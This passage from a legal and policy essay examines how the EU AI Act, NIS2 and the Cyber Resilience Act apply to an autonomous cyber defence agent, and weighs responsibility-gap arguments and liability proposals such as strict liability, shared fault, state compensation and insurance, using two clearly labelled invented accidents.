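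None of these examples settles whether the exclusion applies to a cyber defence agent that can disconnect equipment at a substation. The monitoring software in the first example only sends alerts and has no link to the grid's controls, whereas the agent can affect them. The July 2026 amendment makes the exclusion harder to claim because, under a new paragraph in Article 6, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The articles of an EU law prevail over its preamble, so an agent whose mistake could cut power to a hospital is probably high-risk, even if its provider sells it purely as security software.

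Few agents are likely to meet that test for now because, as Yazdinejad and colleagues report, grid operators normally limit automatic responses to network measures. But cutting a controller off from the network can leave its operators unable to monitor or command it, so even a network measure may affect safety.

The provider initially decides whether its system is high-risk. Even a system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a minor task, such as preparatory work for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this exemption narrowly. Software that finds relevant rules for an official can qualify, but software that recommends a decision in a particular case cannot. An agent that advised an engineer to disconnect a substation would therefore not qualify. Systems that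 profile people do not qualify either, which could rule out an agent that evaluates employees' behaviour to spot stolen accounts.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can ask for this documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This check works best if authorities carry it out before an accident. But a provider that concludes its agent has no listed use, because it is only a cybersecurity tool, does not have to register it, so the authorities may not know it exists.

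### One agent and three buyers

Two other EU laws cover part of what the AI Act leaves out. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires organisations in important sectors, including electricity companies and all but the smallest hospitals, to manage their cyber risks. It takes effect through national laws, which many member states were late in passing. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

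Suppose a European company sells the same cyber defence agent to an army, a grid operator and a hospital. The army orders a version adapted solely for its own use. The grid operator lets the agent disconnect control equipment at substations, which probably makes it high-risk. The hospital lets it isolate computers and reset accounts. The table shows the duties each sale would involve once the postponed rules apply.

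| | Army | Grid operator | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | None under these laws | AI Act: tests against measures chosen in advance. Cyber Resilience Act: outside assessment of the product's security. NIS2: checks that security measures work | Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, as for the grid operator |
| Human oversight | None under these laws | AI Act: trained people who can override and stop the agent. NIS2: management approves and oversees security measures | NIS2 only |
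| Logs | None under these laws | AI Act: automatic logs, kept for at least six months. Cyber Resilience Act: a record of security events, which the user can switch off | Cyber Resilience Act only |
| Incident reports | None under these laws | NIS2: reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and about a month. AI Act: the provider reports serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Cyber Resilience Act: the manufacturer reports exploited flaws | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act, as for the grid operator |

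The army's column is empty because the AI Act, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act all exclude defence. NIS2 exempts public bodies that work in defence, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence. If the army bought the civilian version, the Cyber Resilience Act would still apply to it, and the provider would have to meet the AI Act's requirements because it sells the same system to a grid operator. The army would receive logs and a stop control, though the AI Act would not oblige it to use them. A defence ministry could get the same protection for an adapted version by writing these requirements into its contract.

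For the hospital, the table shows a gap in human oversight. NIS2 makes the hospital's managers responsible for its security measures, but nobody has to be able to stop the agent when it disconnects a laboratory server. Annex III does not list hospitals as critical infrastructure, although it does list some medical uses, such as emergency triage. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the high-risk rules would also cover the agent if it were a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needed an outside assessment. An agent built into a ventilator to protect it could meet both conditions, but one that protects the hospital's whole network would not, even though its mistakes could affect more patients.

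The Cyber Resilience Act does not fill this gap because it mainly concerns the product's own security. An agent that detects and blocks intrusions probably falls into a category that requires an outside assessment. The assessors would examine whether an attacker could take over the agent, but not how often it isolates the wrong computer. The Act separately requires products to minimise disruption to other devices and networks, but it sets no limit on wrongful isolations. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but not its rules on oversight or accuracy.

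NIS2 is more useful after a mistake. It defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability of data or services, which includes accidents. If the agent wrongly shut down the hospital's laboratory system and seriously disrupted care, the hospital would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month after that. However, NIS2 does not require the agent to keep a record of why it acted, so the hospital may be unable to explain the mistake.

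### When the army's version goes on civilian sale

If the company later sells the army's version of the agent to the grid operator, the AI Act's military exclusion no longer applies, because the company is supplying the agent for a civilian purpose. The company then has to meet all the provider's duties. If the army passes the agent on, Recital 24 makes the organisation that uses it for a civilian purpose responsible for compliance. The grid operator would then need to know how the agent was tested and where it fails, and the army may have classified that information.

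A related problem arises if the company sells the agent for ordinary office networks and the grid operator decides on its own to connect it to substations. This changes the system's purpose and makes it high-risk, so the operator takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give the operator technical access for testing. But it has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A single line in the licence could therefore leave the grid operator responsible for an agent it cannot properly examine. The exception is fair to a company whose customer ignores its warning, but it would be fairer if the company always had to disclose dangerous faults it already knew about.

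The postponed dates create another gap. If the company sold the agent to the grid operator in 2026, the high-risk rules would not apply to that model unless its design later changed significantly. It is less clear whether an earlier sale to the army would have the same effect. The Act does not apply to purely military sales, so they should not exempt later civilian sales from the rules, but the amendment does not address this. The Commission could settle the question in its guidelines.

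The Cyber Resilience Act's exemption is similarly ambiguous. It depends on why the company developed or modified the product, while the AI Act's exemption depends on why someone sells or uses it. Under a literal reading, software that a company adapted exclusively for an army might stay exempt after a civilian buys it. A regulator would probably argue that the company no longer intends the software exclusively for defence.

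### Other rules for military AI

No other international instrument applies equivalent safeguards to the army's agent. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, though Verfassungsblog points out that their other human rights obligations still apply. These include the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. Such obligations protect people harmed by a state's AI, but they do not specify how an army must test software or what it must record.

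Britain's Ministry of Defence published a detailed AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, not only in weapons, so it should apply to a cyber defence agent that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would leave out. The ministry's main organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must assess and manage risks throughout a system's life. The policy binds the ministry's staff and contractors whose contracts include it. But the ministry can rewrite it, as the Pentagon can its directive, and outsiders harmed by a breach cannot sue over it. The policy also does not apply to the armies of EU countries.

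NATO's six principles for the use of AI in defence, adopted in October 2021, apply to most EU armies, since 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to the alliance. They call for lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, efforts to reduce bias, and "governability", which includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. Governability resembles the stop control in Article 14 of the AI Act, but the principles are political commitments. They set no testing procedure or period for keeping logs, and no regulator can fine a member that ignores them.

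| | Is it binding? | Is the text public? | Does it cover the army's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | Yes, on states that ratify it, once in force | Yes | No |
| Joint Service Publication 936 | Only within the British ministry and through its contracts | Yes | Only if the army is British |
| NATO's principles | No | Yes | Yes, in NATO countries |

Outsiders can read the British policy and NATO's principles, but neither gives them a right to see the risk assessment for a particular agent. Under the AI Act, a regulator can demand the grid operator's logs and the provider's test results, even if the public never sees them.

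## Ways to assign responsibility when no human acts in real time

Laws such as the AI Act mostly govern what people do before an accident. If a system that complies with them still kills somebody, a court or a military board has to decide who is responsible for the death, even though no person chose the act that caused it. Some philosophers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible in such cases.

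### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that.
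3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules in response to its surroundings. The manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour, and the operator has no manual that describes it. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the machine learns by trial and error.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator therefore had enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this particular failure. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would have to find another way to deal with the harm they do.

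The third step applies better to some defensive systems than to others. Patriot's software followed criteria that programmers had written. Many AI models do not change after delivery, so a deployer can test the exact version that will run. Matthias adds that even a fixed neural network is a black box, because its designers can learn what it does only by testing it. This point is weaker, because testing can still show how often the network fails.

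Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He argued that in a just war someone must be responsible for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He then ruled out every candidate. The programmers are not at fault if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to do so later. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish something that does not suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

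Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots" compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do. It argues that blaming the commander for the deaths they cause would be unfair, but that it would also be unfair to the people killed if nobody were held responsible.

Sparrow did not think his argument applied to the weapons of 2007. He accepted that a commander who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is like one who fires long-range artillery knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place. Most of today's defensive guns, including Phalanx, still fit that comparison, so his argument does not count against them. It applies more to a future weapon that forms its own aims.

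### Replies to the argument

A commander can be responsible for taking a risk without controlling how it turns out. The weakest point in Matthias's argument is a footnote that dismisses statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. A commander who knows that a gun mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a drone knows what danger it poses to passing pilots, even without being able to predict which aircraft it will hit. The commander can leave the gun off, shorten its hours or move it. If the risk was unreasonable, the commander was wrong to take it even if the gun hit nobody.

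The King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* compares responsibility for autonomous systems to responsibility for a dog, an analogy from the ethicist Deane Baker. A dog's owner is responsible for an unexpected attack, even without controlling the dog at that moment. The analogy also suggests a sensible limit to this responsibility. We expect the owner to pay for the injury, and perhaps to be punished for carelessness, but not to be tried as if they had attacked the victim themselves.

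This reply works only if the deployer knew the risk or should have found it out. A commander is not to blame for relying on a false figure if the supplier hid the gun's error rate. The reply also requires a comparison with the alternatives. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if the AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm or protected friendly forces. For example, a captain who switches off a ship's gun to spare passing aircraft puts the crew at risk.

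Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) discusses a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard to allow an autonomous weapon only if someone has already accepted responsibility for acts that nobody could predict or intend. They call this a "moral gambit". It partly answers Sparrow's complaint about fairness, because that person has agreed to be held responsible. But a soldier under orders may not feel free to refuse, and a volunteer who cannot see the test results or change the weapon's limits is still a scapegoat.

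Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility should be shared across the whole chain of command. This fits the Patriot friendly-fire shootings of 2003 well, because many people's earlier decisions contributed to them. The danger is that each person's share becomes too small to act on.

These replies narrow the gap but do not close it. If everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed surrendering soldiers, no person committed murder. But the law already deals with many deaths that nobody intended, and paying compensation does not require a guilty mind. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, go too far when they argue that assigning responsibility becomes impossible if an autonomous cyber weapon mistakenly cuts a hospital's power, because their argument concerns only criminal guilt and there are other kinds of responsibility.

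### States and commanders

According to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons accepted in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm peace research institute, found that participants in the debate had paid little attention to how people would be held responsible in practice.

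The state is the easiest party to identify. Under Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must, where appropriate, pay compensation for violations. If soldiers switch on an autonomous gun, its shots are the state's acts, whoever or whatever chose the target. But the state owes compensation only if it broke a rule. If its forces took every feasible precaution and the gun still hit an airliner, there may be no violation.

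The victims also depend on their own government, because individuals cannot bring a case to the International Court of Justice. After USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States there. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians on board without accepting legal liability.

Under command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, a commander can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. The rule has three elements: a relationship between superior and subordinate, the superior's actual or presumed knowledge of the crime, and a failure to take reasonable steps. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, explains why the rule does not fit autonomous weapons.

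Some lawyers argue that a weapon can count as a subordinate because its commander can send it somewhere, limit its task or withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders can do the same with any weapon, including a rifle, which nobody considers a subordinate. Courts also ask whether the superior could discipline or promote the subordinate, which makes sense only for people. More importantly, the subordinate must have committed a crime, including its mental element, which a machine cannot do. A soldier who operates the weapon could commit a crime, but probably has not done so if they honestly believed that it would fire only at drones.

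The rule still matters when people misuse a weapon. If an operator deliberately sets a gun to fire at civilian aircraft and the commander knows but does nothing, the commander can be guilty. At the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if they "should have known" of the crime, but a civilian superior, such as a company executive, must have known or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

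### Criminal recklessness

Prosecutors could instead charge the deployer with a crime of their own. ITSS Verona, a security research group, argues that responsibility should fall on the combatant who deploys the weapon. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. Charging the deployer therefore works for someone who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but less well for a commander who accepts a small risk, because the court's default test is whether the person knew that the consequence would occur in the ordinary course of events.

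How small the risk is depends on the period that a prosecutor considers. Take a counter-drone gun with an average of 0.04 mistaken engagements a night, or one every 25 nights. If mistakes occur independently, the probability of at least one in $n$ nights is

$$1 - e^{-0.04n}$$

The chance of at least one accident is 4% for one night but 97% for a 90-night deployment. A commander could honestly say each evening that an accident was unlikely that night, but whoever ordered the whole deployment should have known that one was almost certain. That near-certainty alone would not make the order a war crime, since the commander does not intend to attack civilians, but it would make recklessness easier to prove under national laws that punish it. Many countries also punish deaths caused by gross negligence, which does not require proof that the person foresaw the danger.

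### Suits against governments and contractors

The families of some of those killed on Flight 655 sued the United States for negligence and the makers of the Vincennes's Aegis air-defence system for defective design. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the government consents to many claims, but not to those that arise from the military's combatant activities "during time of war". The court held that an undeclared war counts if the executive has deliberately engaged in organised and significant hostilities with another country's forces, and that the exception applies however careless the crew was. The court thought Congress had three reasons for the exception: fear of lawsuits might make soldiers too cautious, war has too many innocent victims to compensate only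 those harmed by negligence, and few Americans would want to punish their forces for defending themselves.

The concern that fear of a lawsuit may make soldiers hesitate under fire is less convincing for an automatic weapon, because no human decides in the moment whether to fire. Liability would instead make the people who train, test and configure the system more careful, usually long before the battle, and that is desirable.

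Aegis's makers were private companies, so they had no sovereign immunity. The Ninth Circuit protected them anyway, ruling that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force. "You don't really have liability in war," says Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*

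Contractors have a separate defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The military's contract required it to open outwards. The court held that a manufacturer is protected from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

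In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the Supreme Court limited when contractors can use this defence. A Taliban operative working for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had built and detonated a bomb there, badly injuring a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army blamed the contractor, Fluor, mainly for failing to supervise the operative. The court held, by six votes to three, that working in a war zone did not by itself protect Fluor, and that Hencely could sue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of.

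Under this reasoning, the liability of an automatic gun's maker depends partly on the wording of the contract. The maker has a stronger defence if the Army told it to treat every slow, low object as a drone than if the Army asked only for 99.9% accuracy and the maker chose the training data itself. The second case resembles an example in *Boyle*, in which a buyer specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build it. It is unsettled whether the protection for weapon makers in *Koohi* survives, since Hencely was an American soldier and not someone the military had fired at.

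Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that greater liability is likely to make contractors reconsider their prices and the risks they take, so the Pentagon may pay for some of the extra care.

### Two invented accidents

Two invented accidents show how proposals for reform would differ from these rules.

In the first case, an army base in a war zone leaves an automatic counter-drone gun on overnight. A civilian light aircraft with a broken transponder flies within range. The gun classifies it as a drone and fires, killing the pilot and a passenger. An operator had a stop button but only four seconds to use it. The maker had updated the gun's classifier a week earlier, and the base commander had doubled the radius of its firing zone the day before the shooting. Real products come close to this. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons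 Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, in July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

In the second case, a private electricity company uses a cyber defence agent. An engineer logs in at night for maintenance, and the agent mistakes this for an attack and isolates a substation. A hospital loses power, its backup generator does not start, and a patient on a ventilator dies. The agent's supplier had recommended requiring human approval before isolating substations, but the company had switched that requirement off. The hospital had not tested its generator for a year.

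Under current American law, the pilot's family would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the army. The patient's family could sue the electricity company but would normally have to prove negligence.

### A named officer or executive

One proposal is to require a named person to approve the system's limits before activation and answer for that decision. This person would need the test results, enough time to study them and the power to refuse. Taddeo and Blanchard's "moral gambit" is a philosophical version of this proposal, and Senator Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official to approve the Pentagon's most consequential uses of AI. Under a comparable rule for British banks, in force since 2016, regulators can penalise a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the part of the business they run.

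The threat of personal penalties encourages the approver to ask awkward questions and keep the limits narrow. In the gun accident, an investigator would ask whether the base commander checked civilian flight routes before enlarging the zone. If not, the army could discipline or prosecute the commander. In the hospital case, the executive who switched off the approval requirement would have to justify ignoring the supplier's advice.

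Holding an official responsible for approving a system does not compensate its victims, which is the main weakness of this approach. It can also produce a scapegoat, particularly if a junior officer has to sign for a system that headquarters has already decided to use. The fairest rule would judge the decision on what the approver knew or should have known at the time, whether or not an accident followed. Fear of blame might still make approvers too cautious, so they should also have to give reasons for refusing a system that would have protected people.

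### Strict liability for the deployer

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for the harm its system does, even if the deployer was careful. The usual justification is that the deployer, like a dog's owner, chose to take the risk and benefits from it. Asaro argues in the Future of Life Institute article that holding manufacturers strictly liable encourages them to make their products as safe as possible.

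Strict liability also affects how much a deployer uses a system. Suppose four civilian aircraft an hour pass the gun, it mistakes one in 1,000 for a drone, and each mistake costs $20 million in compensation. The expected cost is then

$$4 \times 0.001 \times \$20\text{ million} = \$80{,}000 \text{ an hour}$$

If an army had to compensate people harmed by an autonomous gun even when it was not negligent, it would leave the gun on only when the protection was worth more than the compensation it expected to pay. If it were liable only for negligence, and a court considered the gun reasonably safe, it could leave the gun on longer without paying any more compensation.

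The electricity company's incentives would change too. Suppose that seven in eight alerts are real, and that a mistaken isolation costs the company $1 million and everyone else $9 million. A company that counts only its own loss would let the agent act whenever delay would cost more than a seventh of $1 million, or about $143,000. If it had to pay the full $10 million, it would raise that threshold to about $1.43 million and require approval more often.

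However, strict liability for mistaken isolations could make a company too slow to defend the grid. If it waits for approval and a real attack blacks out the hospital, it may owe nothing unless it was negligent. Lawmakers could reduce this bias by also making the company liable for harm from preventable attacks, though it is hard to prove what a faster response would have prevented. Strict liability also makes the deployer pay for hidden software faults, and liability caps in contracts often prevent it from recovering the money from the supplier. For armies, legislators would first have to lift the state's immunity, and the money would come from taxpayers rather than the commander.

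### Shared liability by control over the fault

A court could instead divide the cost according to who controlled each cause. The gun's maker would pay for harm caused by a bad update, and the army would pay for harm caused by a firing zone that was too large. In the hospital case, the court might assign most of the cost to the electricity company for removing the approval step, and smaller shares to the supplier for the false alarm and to the hospital for its untested generator. Schulzke's idea of distributed responsibility provides a moral basis for this approach, and many courts already compare the faults of several defendants in ordinary accident cases.

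If responsibility follows control, each party has a reason to fix what it controls. But control can change over time. Under NSPM-11, a supplier to the American military must not be able to disable a deployed model without government approval. A supplier that has warned of a fault and offered a correction should therefore bear less of the cost if officials leave the faulty version running.

Each party has a reason to blame another, and the pilot's family may wait years for an answer. Immunity makes this worse. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in his Hencely dissent that Fluor might have to pay all the compensatory damages under South Carolina law even if the military was partly at fault, because nobody could make the military pay its share. If each defendant instead owed only its own share and the immune army was 70% responsible, the family would receive 30% of their loss. Where no party is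 immune, the law could have the deployer compensate the family first and then recover the other shares.

### State compensation without proof of fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for "war torts". In 2016 she suggested holding states strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. The pilot's family would need to show only that the army's gun had caused the deaths.

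A compensation scheme for all civilian victims would fill the largest gap in present law, under which a state can owe nothing because its mistake was reasonable. It would also address two of the Ninth Circuit's concerns in *Koohi*, because soldiers would not have to fear lawsuits and no small group of victims would get special treatment. Paying compensation would also give the government some reason to improve its weapons.

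States have made such payments voluntarily. A concurring judge in *Koohi* noted that the United States had paid the estates of the aircraft's passengers while deliberately not admitting wrongdoing. The practice of paying without admitting fault could make a formal scheme easier for governments to accept, but few are likely to commit to compensating an enemy's civilians in a large war. Officials would also struggle to verify claims from places they could not reach. The scheme punishes nobody, and a rich state could treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war.

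Crootof's proposal does not cover the hospital. A government could create a similar fund for accidents with civilian cyber defences. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, paid for by a tax on each dose. Matthias mentioned taxation and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But if every electricity company paid the same tax regardless of its record, the fund would compensate victims without making any company more careful.

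### Licensing with compulsory insurance

Under a licensing system, a company could not run a high-risk agent until a regulator had examined its tests, limits and logs. The company would also have to carry enough insurance to pay victims. Car owners in most countries need insurance for the same reason. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for a death. The Commission's 2022 proposal included neither measure, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

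An insurer could reward safety before anyone is hurt by charging the electricity company less for keeping the approval step. The regulator could suspend the company's licence for removing it. After the accident, the insurer would pay the patient's family even if the company could not.

Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 electricity companies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer pays an average of one claim a year. If all the companies use the same agent and fail together, as CrowdStrike's customers did, the insurer may pay nothing for centuries and then face 1,000 claims at once. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves.

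Insurance policies may exclude the attacks for which a company most needs its autonomous defence agent. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If an agent cut a hospital's power while fighting such an attack, the insurer might refuse to pay. Armies generally do not buy insurance, so a military equivalent of this insurance would need a state fund and a licensing body with access to secret tests.

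### How the proposals compare

The table gives the result of each proposal by itself. Existing criminal law and military discipline would still apply alongside it.

| Proposal | Who pays for the aircraft deaths? | Who pays for the hospital death? | Whom does it punish? | What evidence does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named officer or executive | Nobody | Nobody | The person who approved unreasonable limits | What the approver knew and decided |
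| Strict liability | The army, if legislators lift its immunity | The electricity company | Nobody | That the system caused the deaths |
| Shared liability | The army and the gun's maker, by share of fault | The electricity company, supplier and hospital, by share of fault | Nobody | The cause, and who controlled it |
| State compensation | The state | The state, if it extends the scheme to civilian accidents | Nobody | That the system caused the deaths |
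| Licensing and insurance | A state fund | The insurer | The licence holder, by fine or loss of licence | The cause, and whether the deployer kept to its licence |

Several of these proposals work well together, though none is sufficient alone. A victim's family could receive prompt payment without proving fault, the payer could then recover the money from whoever controlled the cause of the harm, and the person who approved reckless limits for the system could face a separate inquiry. This combination would avoid much of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, because compensating families would not require convicting a blameless officer.

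### Why logs decide most of these questions

Even no-fault compensation requires proof that the system caused the harm, and the other proposals require much more. For the gun, investigators need the sensor data, the software version, the limits in force, the operator's display and the exact time of each step. They also need to know who changed the firing zone and what warnings that person had received.

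With these records, they can replay the encounter. If the gun holds fire with the old classifier and shoots with the new one, the update helped cause the shooting. If the gun would also have held fire within the old zone, the commander's change to the zone helped cause it too, and the maker and the commander share the blame. Without the old version of the classifier, the maker can always argue that its update changed nothing.

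The cyber defence agent is harder to replay because a language model may choose differently each time. Investigators can run the same alert many times and compare how often each version isolates the substation. If the old version does so with probability $p_0$ and the new one with a higher probability $p_1$, the chance that the update caused the mistake is roughly

$$1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

If the old version isolates the substation in two runs out of 100 and the new one in 60, the probability that the update caused the isolation is 97%. Many civil courts ask whether causation is more likely than not, which here means that the update must have more than doubled the risk. The calculation assumes that the update did not also prevent mistakes the old version would have made in the same situation. It also requires a saved copy of each model, its settings and the information it received, so a supplier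 that overwrites old versions destroys evidence needed for the calculation.

The party that keeps the logs is often the one that would have to pay damages. Hencely could rely on the Army's investigation, which had found against the contractor, but the pilot's family would be suing the army itself. Alito also warned that such lawsuits could force the government to choose between disclosing sensitive documents and claiming they are state secrets. An outside investigator with security clearance could examine the gun's records without publishing them. If a deployer has lost logs it had a duty to keep, courts should presume the logs would have supported the victim's case. Otherwise the deployer would gain from broken recorders like those of the Patriot battalion in 2003.

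Some disputes would remain even with perfect logs. Logs can show that the commander expected a mistaken shot every 25 nights, but not whether protecting the base justified that error rate.
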